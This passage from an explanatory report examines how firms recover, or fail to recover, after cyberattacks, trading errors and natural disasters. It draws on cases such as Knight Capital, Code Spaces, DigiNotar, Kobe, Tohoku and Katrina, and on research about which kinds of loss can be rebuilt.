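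ZEGO, the Bavarian textile finisher, also failed after going back to work. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть недель без работы — и 37 лет истории коту под хвост*, dates the attack to 29 March 2026. Work stopped for almost six weeks, so it resumed around 10 May, but news of the insolvency came in mid-July. Managers spent the weeks between trying to make up the losses. The delay fits the worked example, in which the cash runs out after work resumes, although ZEGO has not published the figures that would confirm this.

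CircleID reports that ZEGO's customers include the clothing brands Jako, Seidensticker and Olymp. The company's future probably depends on whether its customers wait. Filing for insolvency may give it more time, because the German state covers up to three months of unpaid wages when an employer becomes insolvent. For a firm with 60 staff, this could be worth more than a bank loan, since wages are usually among the largest weekly costs and the money does not have to be repaid in the same way.

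### Bills for other people's data

American Medical Collection Agency (AMCA) collected unpaid bills for US medical laboratories. Intruders had access to its payment system for about eight months until March 2019 and exposed the data of more than 20 million patients. AMCA's parent company filed for bankruptcy that June, about two weeks after the breach became widely known.

AMCA failed because it lost its largest clients and had to notify patients of what had happened, not because of an outage. The clients that stopped sending it work included the laboratory companies Quest and LabCorp. AMCA spent $3.8 million on posting more than seven million letters to patients, and its owner lent it $2.5 million to help pay for them. By the time it filed for bankruptcy, it had cut its staff from 113 to 25. In terms of the formula, the repair bill R was larger than the company could pay, and its income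 was not going to return, so a bigger bank balance would only have delayed the failure.

National Public Data, a US background-check company, lost business in the same way after hackers stole millions of personal records, and faced several class-action lawsuits. It tried to wind down in an orderly way through bankruptcy, but a Florida judge dismissed the bankruptcy case within a month, agreeing with the US Justice Department that the company's lack of suitable insurance put the public at risk. Bloomberg Government also quotes a vice-president at the insurer Hiscox who estimates that 75% of small US businesses have too little cyber insurance, though Hiscox has an interest in selling them more.

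Sanabria argues in the Defenders Initiative's May 2026 slides, *Rebuilding Security Strategy from Breach Lessons*, that people judge a company on how it handles a breach rather than on having one. A list of failures can't establish this, because it contains no survivors for comparison. The slides describe the response of PowerSchool, a school software company, as among the worst ever, yet the company did not close. Rankiteo reports that Sanabria praised CrowdStrike, a security company, for apologising on the day its faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. CrowdStrike also had about $4 billion in cash. Candour probably helps a company keep its customers, but these examples can't separate the effect of candour from the effect of money.

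### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, with about 1,500 staff, lost its independence because of a software error that lasted 45 minutes. On 1 August 2012 its staff put new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, where old code began sending out large numbers of unintended orders. Knight traded about 397 million shares before its staff stopped the error, and lost more than $460 million.

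Knight's loss came from an error, not an attack, but it shows when the length of an attack window would matter. Knight had about $365 million in cash. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have come to about $10 million a minute and exceeded the company's cash after 36 minutes. If staff had stopped the trading after ten minutes, Knight would have lost about $100 million, which it could have paid. Losses at KNP or ZEGO grew with each week of the outage, while Knight's grew with each minute of the error because every trade committed its money and other firms had no duty to undo the deal.

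A group of investors rescued Knight within days by putting in $400 million in exchange for securities that they could convert into roughly 70% of the company. One of them, the trading firm Getco, agreed that December to buy Knight for $3.75 a share, and the merger took effect in July 2013. The shares were worth $10.33 the day before the error, so the owners lost almost two-thirds of their money. Knight's customers lost very little, since the trading business carried on under the new owners.

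### Insolvency, closure and the last straw

An insolvent company can't pay its debts, but it may keep operating, as ZEGO did. KNP closed, but a buyer took over one of its subsidiaries and kept about 170 jobs. Knight never filed for bankruptcy, but it stopped being an independent company.

Bankruptcy records can therefore overcount or undercount business failures. They include companies that keep trading, and they leave out those whose owners pay what they can and close. US courts received about 23,000 business bankruptcy filings in 2024, while several hundred thousand US firms with employees close in an ordinary year. Very small firms, which make up most of Sanabria's list, are the least likely to go through a court.

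The cause of a failure is harder to establish than the failure itself. Knight had been profitable, and only the shock explains why it needed $400 million in a week. AMCA's collapse also followed directly from its breach. For KNP, Stoli and the napkin maker Fasana, the attack may have been the last of several problems. Managers in such cases have a reason to emphasise the attack, because it is easier to explain to creditors than a bad business decision. Researchers face the same difficulty with bankruptcies after Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

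An attack does far less damage when it closes a firm that was already likely to fail than when it is the only reason the firm closes. Suppose the firm with sales of 100 a year had an even chance of failing each year without any attack. Its expected future sales would be worth about 86, compared with 1,250 for a firm that would have lasted forever, even though each would count as one closure on a list.

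Studies can also miss slow failures if they check on organisations only six months after an attack. Michigan SBDC's *Real‑World Cyber Incidents Hitting Small U.S. Tech Businesses* includes St. Margaret's Health, a hospital group in rural Illinois. A ransomware attack in February 2021 stopped one of its hospitals from billing insurers for months. The group closed in June 2023, after the pandemic and staff shortages had weakened it further.

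## What earthquakes, floods and bombing show

St. Margaret's Health closed more than two years after its ransomware attack, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted without it. Natural disasters make such questions easier to answer. Hackers choose their victims, and they may favour firms with poor defences that are also badly run in other ways. An earthquake can flatten one workshop and spare the one next door for reasons unrelated to how either is managed, so researchers can use the spared workshop to judge fairly well what would have happened to the other without the earthquake. Government censuses also cover small plants year after year, so researchers can see closures that are missing from studies of company accounts.

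### Kobe, building by building

After the Kobe earthquake of 1995, surveyors graded the damage to every registered building in the city, from little or none to collapse, with a separate grade for fire. Cole, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *Natural disasters and spatial heterogeneity in damages*, matched these grades to the addresses of Kobe's manufacturing plants, using a census that covers plants of every size from 1992 to 2007. A plant's age, size, wages and productivity did not predict how badly the earthquake damaged its building, as one would expect if the damage was close to random.

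Damaged plants were more likely to close than undamaged ones for about seven years. If D is the share of its value that a plant's building lost and t is the number of years since the earthquake, the main estimate of the plant's closure risk, as a multiple of an undamaged plant's, is

Relative risk = (3.83 × 0.83ᵗ)ᴰ

Cole and colleagues treat a collapsed building as a 75% loss. A plant with that loss has 2.7 times an undamaged plant's risk of closing at first, 1.8 times after three years, and the same risk after about seven. The plants that have closed by then do not reopen. If 7% of undamaged plants close each year, about 60% of them are left after seven years, compared with about 40% of the plants in collapsed buildings.

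These estimates leave out the plants that closed at once. The earthquake disrupted the census for 1994, so the researchers could study only plants that were still operating in 1995. But they also had to count plants that moved out of Kobe as closures, which overstates the number of failures.

Debt may explain why some plants failed so late. Only 3% of property in the Kobe area was insured against earthquakes, so many firms borrowed to rebuild and then had to repay the loans while the Japanese economy was barely growing. Their undamaged competitors did not have these loans to repay. Petersen Health Care, the nursing-home operator, similarly went bankrupt months after its computers were working again.

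The weakest plants were in the most danger of closing. The figure of 3.83 in the formula rises to 5.7 for the least productive quarter of plants and to 8.0 for the smallest quarter. Economists call this a "cleansing" effect, because closing the least productive plants raises an industry's average productivity. So some of the lost plants would probably have closed soon anyway.

Among plants still open in 2007, the damaged ones became more productive than the undamaged ones, though the gain disappeared after about eight years. The paper's text puts the initial gain at 1.10%, but the coefficient behind it implies about 10% for a building that was a total loss. Owners may have replaced old machines with better ones. They may also have rebuilt only the plants with good prospects, in which case the survivors would look better even if the earthquake had improved none of them.

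### Worse off than plants elsewhere

Tanaka (2013), in *The Impacts of Natural Disasters on Plants' Growth*, found that the 1995 Kobe earthquake severely harmed the plants that survived it. Tanaka matched each surviving plant in the six worst-hit districts with a plant elsewhere in Japan that was in the same industry and had been of similar size in 1993. In 1995 the Kobe plants' value added (sales minus the cost of the materials and services they bought) was about 15% lower than that of their matches. The gap narrowed to about 10% in 1996 and was still about 10% in 1998. The Kobe plants also had about 7% fewer workers than their matches in 1998.

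This looks like a lasting loss, although three years is too short to be sure. It also covers only the plants that survived. Of the plants in the 1993 census, 44% were missing from the data by 1998, though some had only moved away or shrunk below the census's minimum size.

The two studies are compatible because they compare Kobe's damaged plants with different groups. Suppose similar plants elsewhere in Japan each produce 100 units, undamaged plants in Kobe produce 85 because the whole city has lost customers and workers, and damaged plants in Kobe produce 90 because they have new machines. The damaged plants then produce about 6% more than the undamaged plants in Kobe but 10% less than the plants elsewhere. Only the comparison with plants elsewhere captures the city's loss of customers and workers, because that loss affects both groups in Kobe.

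Cole and colleagues measured productivity as output per worker or per unit of all inputs, while Tanaka measured total value added. If value added is 10% lower and the workforce is 7% smaller, value added per worker is only about 3% lower, so most of the loss Tanaka found came from plants becoming smaller. A plant that closed in 2003 would also count as a survivor in Tanaka's study but not in Cole and colleagues' productivity estimates.

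A longer comparison suggests that much of the citywide loss faded. *Structural Estimation at the Product Level* (Hamano, Wongkaew and colleagues, 2026) tracks about 300 products that both Kobe and Nagoya, an undamaged industrial city, made before the earthquake. Relative to Nagoya, Kobe's sales of the average product were about 9% lower in 1995 and 13% lower in 1998. These sales estimates are significant only at the 10% level, but the number of plants making each product also fell by about 10%, and that result is much more certain.

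Hamano and colleagues call these losses persistent, which describes the 1990s better than the years that followed. Given the sample sizes, their last estimate must pool all the years from 2000 to 2013, and it puts Kobe's sales only 1% behind Nagoya's. The margin of error runs from about 16% behind to 17% ahead, so a lasting loss of 10% is still possible. There were also large differences between products, some of which did better in Kobe than in Nagoya from the start.

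Kobe's decline looks much less severe when compared with Nagoya's. Sales of the average product in Kobe were more than a third lower in 2000–2013 than in 1993, but they had fallen almost as far in Nagoya.

### Fewer bankruptcies, more closures

After the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan's Tohoku region in March 2011, the bankruptcy rate in the affected area fell. Uchida and Ono (2015), in *Natural disasters, natural selection, and firm exit*, report yearly rates from the database of a large Japanese credit bureau and count voluntary closures separately.

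| Twelve months | Bankruptcies | Voluntary closures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 – February 2011 | 0.47% | 1.31% | 1.78% |
| March 2011 – February 2012 | 0.21% | 1.43% | 1.64% |
| March 2012 – February 2013 | 0.16% | 2.03% | 2.19% |

More firms closed in the second year after the earthquake than before it. Fewer than one in ten of them went bankrupt, so looking only at bankruptcies would give the false impression that the disaster had been good for business.

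Uchida and Ono suggest that public aid kept damaged firms from defaulting. By 2013 the government had set aside ¥25 trillion for reconstruction, part of which paid for subsidies, loans and loan guarantees for firms. Aid could keep a firm solvent without giving its owner a reason to carry on. The region's population was ageing and shrinking, and an owner of 70 with no successor might well close the firm instead of rebuilding. This explanation is plausible, but Uchida and Ono did not test it and say they have little evidence for it.

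The overall rates are low partly because they cover every firm headquartered in the affected area, including many that the water never reached. Nearly 75% of business premises closed in places where the tsunami was more than eight metres deep, according to *An Empirical Study on Long Term Effects of Post Disaster Reconstruction Policies* (Kawakami, Ishida and Iwasaki, 2026). Some of those businesses probably reopened elsewhere, since damaged firms were more likely to relocate. Even so, the difference between 2% and 75% shows that a regional average is a poor guide to how the worst-hit firms fared.

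The Tohoku bankruptcies also provide no evidence of cleansing. Firms with poor credit scores were more likely to go bankrupt, but this was equally true outside the affected area. However, Kawakami and colleagues counted all closures and found that most were of businesses with low productivity, as in Kobe. Aid could explain the difference if it prevented weak firms from going bankrupt but not from closing.

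### Size and credit after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005. In *Taken by Storm*, Basker and Miranda (2013) studied shops, restaurants and hotels in Mississippi. Far fewer people left for good there than in New Orleans, so a business that reopened could still find customers. They used government damage maps to identify about 920 businesses in damaged areas. Before the storm, these businesses were similar in size and age to those in undamaged areas.

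Damage lowered a business's chance of surviving to 2006 by 20 to 25 percentage points. It did less harm to businesses that belonged to large chains or old firms. Each doubling of the number of branches in a chain reduced the effect of severe damage on the closure rate by 1.4 points, and each doubling of the firm's age reduced it by 3.7 points. On these figures, severe damage would raise the closure risk of a branch in a 64-branch chain by about 8 points less than it would for a one-shop firm of the same age.

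Access to money probably explains much of this advantage. A chain can use income from its other branches to pay for a ruined one, but the owner of a single shop has to borrow. Some small firms on the Gulf Coast had lost the financial records they needed to apply for loans, much as KNP did in its ransomware attack. After Hurricane Sandy struck the New York area in 2012, Collier et al. (2019) found that affected firms were about twice as likely as unaffected ones to apply for credit, and more than twice as likely to report that credit had become harder to get.

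In their 2013 draft, Basker and Miranda emphasised evidence that the storm had removed weaker businesses early. Damaged businesses that reopened were less likely to close in later years than businesses that had never been damaged. However, the published version, *Taken by Storm* (Basker and Miranda, 2018), linked the closures of small businesses to a shortage of finance, which can close even a firm worth saving if it lasts for six months, and concluded that more had closed than was good for society.

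The best test of whether damaged firms close for lack of money is to give money to some and not to others that are almost identical. *After the Storm* (Collier, Howell and Rendell, 2024) came close to this with US government disaster loans, for which 167,000 businesses applied between 2005 and 2017. The chance of approval jumped at certain credit scores, so some owners got a loan and others with nearly the same score did not. A loan reduced the chance of closure by 13 percentage points and of bankruptcy by 3.8 points. Of the firms the government turned down, 21% closed, so lack of money may have caused a large share of those closures.

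The benefit lasted for as long as the researchers followed the firms, up to seven years after the disaster. If the loans had merely delayed the failure of hopeless firms, the benefit would have shrunk as those firms struggled to repay. The loans also led private lenders to lend more, starting about six months after approval. Collier and colleagues think the government loans reduced private lenders' uncertainty about whether damaged firms would complete their repairs.

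However, money does not help every kind of business recover. After the 2004 tsunami, researchers gave grants to randomly chosen firms in Sri Lanka. According to Cole and colleagues' summary of the results, the grants helped retailers but not manufacturers.

### How a city recovers when its firms do not

Whole cities have recovered from much greater destruction. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the Allied bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed about half of the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. They asked whether the cities that shrank most during the war grew fastest after it. In simplified form, their test was

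growth after the war = a + b × growth during the war

Growth here means the change in the logarithm of a city's share of Japan's population. If b is 0, a city that lost a tenth of its share in the war regained none of it, and if b is −1, it regained all of it. Davis and Weinstein used the number of deaths and destroyed buildings to isolate the part of the wartime change due to bombing, and found b was close to −1. Most cities were back to their old relative size within about 15 years. Research on bombed German cities, which Cole and colleagues also cite, found no long-run effect on city size either.

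In a later paper on 114 Japanese cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that cities usually recovered even their particular prewar industries. One explanation is that the harbour, flat land and nearby customers that drew an industry to a city are still there after the bombing, and many of the skilled workers come back. However, these studies measure shares of a national total, so they cannot detect losses that every city suffered equally. They also do not follow individual firms.

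An industry can recover fully while many of its firms do not, because other firms can replace the lost output. Suppose a town has 100 bakeries that each sell 1 unit of bread, and an earthquake permanently closes 30 of them. Demand stays at 100 units. If each of the 70 surviving bakeries expands by 10%, they sell 77 units, and new bakeries can sell the other 23. The town's bread industry has recovered completely, but 30 owners have lost their businesses. Figures for total bread sales would be the same if all 100 bakeries had reopened.

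Kobe's productivity followed this pattern. Cole and colleagues calculate that output per worker in the city's manufacturing rose by 14.8% between 1992 and 2007. New plants added about one and a half times that much, closures of unproductive plants added a little more, and plants that stayed open throughout pulled the average down. In New Orleans, people started businesses at a significantly higher rate after Katrina, according to The Data Center's *Entrepreneurs' resilience in New Orleans shined after Hurricane Katrina* (2025). In Tohoku, jobs came back faster than business premises, so the average workplace must have become larger.

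New firms do not always make up for those that close. In 2007 Kobe's manufacturing output was still 11% below its 1993 level, while the rest of Japan had passed its own 1993 level in 1996. Kobe's sake breweries were producing only 40% of what they had before the earthquake. Cole and colleagues also cite an estimate that average incomes near the epicentre fell permanently. *Taken by Storm* (Basker and Miranda, 2014) found that businesses on the worst-hit parts of the Mississippi coast had not recovered within five years. Basker and Miranda attribute this partly to the closures themselves, because a surviving shop gets fewer passing customers when the shops around it are empty.

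The wider economy may explain why bombed cities did better than Kobe. Japan's economy grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s, so anyone who rebuilt a factory could expect to sell what it made. Kobe rebuilt during a long stagnation. Its shoemakers also faced cheap Chinese competitors, and its port was already losing ground to others in Asia.

### What carries over to cyberattacks

The evidence about money probably applies to cyberattacks with little change. A hacked firm, like a flooded one, has to pay for repairs while its income has stopped. Lenders may doubt that it has removed the intruders, just as they doubt that a flooded firm will finish its repairs. If plants in Kobe kept closing because of debt, small firms could also go on failing for years after a brief cyberattack. The studies that follow cyberattack victims for three to five years cover listed companies, so they would miss these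 failures.

The physical damage is harder to compare, because most cyberattacks leave the building, the machines and the staff unharmed. A firm can also keep a spare copy of its data, whereas hardly any firm can afford a spare factory. Kobe's closure rates therefore probably overstate the danger to a firm with good backups. But a firm that loses its data and has no backups may be worse off in one respect than a firm whose factory has burned down, because it can't buy replacements for its customer records as it could for machines.

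A disaster also hits a whole region, which can make things worse or better for each firm there. Customers move away, roads close and suppliers stop delivering. But local competitors may have closed too, and the government may offer loans and postpone tax deadlines, as it did after Katrina. When hackers attack a single firm, its customers can still spend and its transport links still work, but its competitors are open and it normally gets no disaster aid. The best guide to such an attack is the comparison between damaged and undamaged plants within Kobe, because both groups were exposed to the same regional slump. Tanaka's loss of 10% includes the effect of that slump, so it shouldn't be applied to a single hacked firm.

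Finally, unlike earthquakes, hackers may strike again because their victim has rebuilt. They can return through a weakness the firm has not found, or because it paid them the first time. Even the bombed cities are a poor guide to recovery under repeated attack, because Davis and Weinstein measured their recovery after the bombing had ended.

The risk of another attack can cost a firm more than the first attack. Suppose the first attack causes the four-week stoppage that costs 7.7, and permanently raises the annual chance of another such attack by 10 percentage points. The firm then loses an extra 0.77 a year on average, which has a present value of about 9.6 at a discount rate of 8%. If the firm finds and fixes the weakness within a year, the extra cost is only about 0.7. A firm that quickly restores its old systems without fixing the weakness that let the hackers in may therefore lose more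 than one that takes an extra week to find and fix it.

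## Which losses can be rebuilt

How long an organisation takes to recover depends partly on what it has lost, which could be equipment, data, people, secrets or the trust of outsiders. An organisation with enough money can replace most equipment in a few weeks, but it can't make stolen information secret again, however much it spends. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Loss | What replaces it | Typical time | What makes it irreplaceable |
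|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | New machines, repairs, or the use of someone else's machines | Days to months | Little, unless nobody makes the machine any more |
| Data | A copy | Hours to weeks | No copy exists and nobody can re-create the records |
| People | Hiring and training | Months to decades | They knew things nobody had written down, or they attracted other good people |
| Trust | Evidence that the problem is over, and time | Months to years | The organisation cannot prove what happened |
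| Secrets | A new secret | Minutes to years | The secret is a fact that cannot change, such as a medical history |

### Equipment and people

Office computers are standard products, and Maersk rebuilt its whole network in ten days after NotPetya. Skilled people are much harder to replace. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared physical and human losses at German and Austrian university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics.

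From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or whom it considered politically unreliable. Some departments lost nobody and others lost more than half their staff. Allied bombing later destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. Neither the government nor the bombers chose departments for the quality of their research, so later differences between departments are good evidence of the effects of losing staff or buildings.

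Losing 10% of its scientists to dismissals reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how much output typically varies). Losing 10% of its buildings to bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The effect of the bombing had disappeared by 1961, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, 47 years after they began. If the loss from the dismissals stayed at 0.2 throughout that period, and the loss from the bombing shrank steadily to zero between 1945 and 1961, the total loss from the dismissals is about nine times as large at a discount rate of 8%.

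The dismissals did lasting damage partly because leading scientists attract other good scientists. A department that had lost its best people hired weaker scientists afterwards, who then influenced later appointments. Many of those dismissed were unusually good, so the result may not apply to ordinary staff. Laboratories have become far more expensive since the 1930s, so losing a building today could do more harm than it did then.

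The war in Ukraine may eventually provide a modern comparison. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, report that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. The war had damaged buildings or equipment at 22% of top universities, and about 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. If Ukraine follows the German pattern, its research will depend more on whether those scientists return than on how fast the universities rebuild.

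The bond broker Cantor Fitzgerald seems to be a counterexample. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 658 of its 960 New York employees, but the firm made a substantial profit in the last quarter of that year, according to Institutional Investor's *Cantor Fitzgerald*.

Cantor survived largely because it had already automated much of its work. Its electronic trading subsidiary, eSpeed, resumed trading US government bonds two days after the attack, according to FIA's *Remembering September 11*. The attack had destroyed about 1,000 workstations, but eSpeed had staff in other cities and 23 main locations around the world, according to eWeek's *eSpeed Lifts Cantor Fitzgerald*.

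Luck also helped eSpeed. It lost 180 people, including its president, but Institutional Investor's *Joseph Noviello of eSpeed keeping faith keeping focus* reports that the man most responsible for building its trading systems was on a fishing trip. Many of the technology staff usually came to work after nine, and the plane hit the building at about 8:45.

The brokers who made deals by telephone were much harder to replace. Cantor closed most of its telephone broking business, which had once handled about a quarter of off-exchange trades in US government bonds. Fox News' *Cantor Fitzgerald surviving 9/11 and thriving* quotes an admission that there were "many divisions we couldn't rebuild". In May 2002, the firm was operating with a smaller staff and several fewer products (The Washington Times, 2002). Cantor took most of a decade to rebuild its main bond and share trading businesses.

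Cantor's history is compatible with Waldinger's result, because the company survived but many of its teams did not. Cantor could also hire experienced brokers from rivals, whereas a mathematics department in 1935 had few candidates as good as the people it had lost. Electronic trading would probably have replaced many of the telephone brokers anyway, so the attack may have hastened that change.

Cantor's later success is weak evidence of how completely it recovered. In *Howard Lutnick’s Sons Score Record Year as Cantor Denies Trump Conflicts*, Gillespie (2025) reports that the firm was on course for record revenue of more than $2.5 billion, helped by cryptocurrency and other business it did not have in 2001. Nobody knows how large the firm would have been without the attack. People also tell Cantor's story because it survived, so it is not a typical example of a firm that loses two-thirds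 of the staff in one office.

Cyberattacks rarely kill employees, but they can break up a team. After the haulage group KNP closed following a cyberattack, for example, buying back its lorries would not have brought its staff back together.

### Data

An organisation with a good backup can usually recover its data, though not always quickly. Copying 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days. The organisation also loses whatever it recorded after the last backup. If intruders were in the network for weeks, the latest backup may contain their back doors, and an older one will be missing more work.

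Code Spaces, a company that stored software developers' code, closed in 2014 because an intruder had deleted many of its backups as well as its data. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reproduced the company's closing notice. On 17 June someone flooded its servers with traffic and left messages demanding a large fee to stop. The intruder had also got into the control panel Code Spaces used to manage the computers and storage it rented from Amazon.

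Staff tried to regain control by changing the passwords, but the intruder had already created spare logins and began deleting things after noticing the attempt. By the time staff locked the intruder out, most of the company's data, backups and machine configurations were partly or completely gone. The episode took 12 hours. The intruder never broke into the machines themselves, because the control panel was enough to delete them.

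The notice lists "offsite backups" among the losses. A copy in another building is safe from a fire, but not from an intruder who can delete both copies from the same screen. To survive this kind of attack, a backup has to be offline or require a login that the intruder does not have.

After the attack on Code Spaces, customers could still export all the code stored in one common system, Git, and some of the code stored in another, Subversion. The company said it was closing because of the cost of dealing with the attack, the refunds it expected to owe and the damage to its credibility. Code Spaces sold safe storage, so when it lost customers' files it also lost their trust, and had little left to sell.

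Some customers probably lost less than Code Spaces did, because a developer who uses Git normally has a full copy of the code and its history on their own computer. But Subversion keeps the history on the central server, and the repositories the intruder deleted outright were in Subversion. Those customers may have lost their old versions permanently.

Maersk came close to a similar loss in 2017, when the NotPetya malware destroyed nearly all its copies of the records that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, only because a power cut had taken the office offline before the malware reached it.

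Intact backups appear to speed up recovery. In 2024 the security company Sophos surveyed almost 3,000 IT staff whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. Among organisations with undamaged backups, 46% had fully recovered within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups the attackers had damaged. Attackers who can reach the backups are probably more skilled and do more damage elsewhere too, so the backups may explain only part of the gap. An organisation that has never tested restoring its backups may also find out during an attack that some files are missing or that nobody has the password.

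Paying a ransom is a poor substitute for a backup. The criminals' decryption program may be slow or faulty, and in some AI-run attacks even the attacker could not recover the data.

### Trust

An organisation can't restore trust by itself, because other people decide whether to trust it. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued digital certificates, which prove to a web browser that a website is genuine. Browsers accept certificates only from issuers that their makers trust, and a certificate from any other issuer is almost worthless, so DigiNotar depended on the decisions of very few browser makers.

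According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the breach, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff discovered false certificates on 19 July, cancelled the ones they knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of July they believed they had contained the problem. But they had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which someone used in August to spy on traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

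The public learned of the false Google certificate on 28 August. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the news broke.

DigiNotar failed because nobody could tell which of its certificates were genuine, even though its computers still worked. An intruder had taken over all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with the logs, which were kept on the same servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others that looked identical to real ones. New servers would not have solved this, because they could not replace the missing evidence of which certificates had already been issued.

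The intruder left a signature on one of DigiNotar's servers. Fox-IT reported that the same signature had appeared after a March 2011 breach at Comodo, a larger certificate issuer. Comodo survived its breach. It knew that the intruder had obtained nine false certificates, and it quickly cancelled them and warned the browser makers. That supports the view that an organisation can keep others' trust if it can show exactly what went wrong. But Comodo's size may also have protected it, because rejecting all its certificates would have disrupted much of the web.

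VASCO, the American security company that owned DigiNotar, lost much less than DigiNotar did. It had bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for $12.9 million (SecureIDNews, *VASCO buys Netherland’s DigiNotar*, 2011). When DigiNotar went bankrupt, VASCO (2011) stressed that the two companies' systems were completely separate. It had no plans to return to the certificate business soon, but expected to use some of DigiNotar's technology in its own products.

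VASCO reported that DigiNotar had cost it $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2011, while profit from the rest of its business had more than tripled. Whether the case looks like recovery from a bad purchase or a company going out of business therefore depends on whether one studies VASCO's accounts or DigiNotar's.

### Secrets

Restoring a system from a backup replaces missing data, but it does not undo the theft of a secret. The owner usually still has the original, but has lost the advantage of being the only one who knows it.

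Some secrets are easy to replace. A company can change a password in minutes and a bank can issue a new card within days, which makes the stolen version useless. But patients can't change their medical histories, and a manufacturer can't easily invent a new formula that works as well as the old one. When secrets like these are stolen, the victim can only limit what others do with them, for example by suing a competitor that uses the formula.

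The cost of a stolen secret depends on how long it would have stayed valuable. Suppose a secret brings a firm with sales of 100 a year an extra profit of 1 each year, and a theft ends that advantage. If rivals would have worked it out within three years anyway, the loss has a present value of about 2.6 at a discount rate of 8%, close to the 2.3 in profit the firm loses in a four-week stoppage. If the secret would have lasted 20 years, the loss is 9.8.

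American Superconductor, a US maker of wind-turbine controls, suffered a loss of this kind without any outage. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, obtained its software through a bribed employee. US prosecutors said American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. Sinovel had also stopped paying for goods it had ordered, so the theft was not the only cause. Restoring a backup would not have helped, because the theft had not damaged any systems.

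A victim who pays a ransom for stolen data also can't be confident that the data is secret again, because the thief can't prove that no copies remain. When British police took over the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had paid.

### Partners and spare capacity

The best-documented example of partners speeding up a recovery followed a 1997 factory fire at Aisin Seiki, the only supplier of a brake valve that nearly every Toyota vehicle needed. The fire began at 4:18 a.m. on 1 February, and by 9 a.m. it had almost completely destroyed the valve production lines, along with special machines that could take months to replace. Toyota had two or three days of valves in stock.

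*Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with managers at six of the companies. Aisin faxed its design drawings to other firms and asked them to make the valves. Sixty-two agreed, including Toyota and a sewing-machine maker that had never made a car part. About 150 more helped indirectly, for example by finding tools.

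The work was difficult because the firms had to use general-purpose machines, and Aisin's staff knew how to make the valve only with the special ones. So the other firms worked out their own methods and shared solutions at meetings Aisin organised. Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, delivered first and was producing valves in volume by 4 February. Nearly all of Toyota's plants closed on 4 and 5 February, but all were open again by 10 February and back to planned output about a week later.

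Aisin's own factory took much longer to recover. When Toyota was back to full production, Aisin was making less than 10% of the valves Toyota needed. That share reached 60% by mid-March and almost 100% by the end of the month. With help from its partners, Toyota returned to normal about six weeks before the burned production lines did.

Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles, or four and a half days of planned output, but said it made up most of them through overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the unavoidable losses at ¥20 billion to ¥30 billion. The firms that helped began work without agreeing a price. Aisin later paid their direct expenses, and Toyota gave its main suppliers more than ¥15 billion in total. Many of these firms had reasons beyond generosity to help, because they were losing money every day that Toyota's plants stayed shut and hoped for future orders.

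Nishiguchi and Beaudet measured resilience by the dates on which production restarted. They had no comparison group, but help from Toyota's partners clearly caused the fast restart, because the partners were making more than 90% of the valves. Nishiguchi and Beaudet also credit years of joint problem-solving among Toyota's suppliers. This is less certain, because we can't tell from a single success whether a group of firms without that history would have managed as well.

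Other firms can also lend machining time more easily than computer systems. Another factory can make a valve from a drawing, but it can't send a hacked firm's invoices without that firm's customer records. Partners may even disconnect from the victim because they fear the attack will spread to them.

A little more stock could have prevented most of Toyota's stoppage. The valves cost at most ¥1,400 each and the plant made 32,500 a day, so ten days of stock would have been worth no more than ¥455 million. Tying up that money at 8% would have cost about ¥36 million a year, compared with a loss of ¥20 billion. The truck maker Isuzu, which held five days of stock and could switch to models without the valve, kept its plants open.

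However, Toyota could not have known which of a vehicle's 30,000 parts would run out. If the parts for one car cost ¥1 million, ten days of stock for everything would tie up ¥155 billion and cost more than ¥12 billion a year. That would make sense only if such a fire happened about every two years. Spares are most worthwhile for things that are cheap to hold and whose absence stops everything. For many organisations, a backup of their data meets both conditions.

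Larger studies also find that spare stock helps. Newswise, a press-release service, summarises a study that measured firms' initial loss, greatest loss and total loss over time after disruptions to their operations. Severe disruptions had less effect on all three in firms with more spare stock. This is a correlation, and firms that can afford extra stock may have other advantages that explain it.

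Ohio State University's *Economic resilience actions avert losses when disaster strikes* describes research on firms affected by Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey. The firms spent $18.5 million on measures to keep working or recover faster, which the researchers estimate prevented $84.4 million in losses, more than $4 for every dollar spent. Some measures prevented up to 74% of the potential loss and others prevented none. The firms still lost more than $1.1 billion, far more than the measures prevented. The figure for prevented losses is also less reliable than the amount spent, because it estimates losses that didn't happen.

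### Cash and good relations

The best evidence that money helps firms recover is the study of US disaster loans, which comes close to showing a causal effect. Cash reserves should help in the same way, by giving a firm more time before it runs out of money, but firms with large reserves also tend to be profitable and careful, so the effect of the cash itself is hard to isolate.

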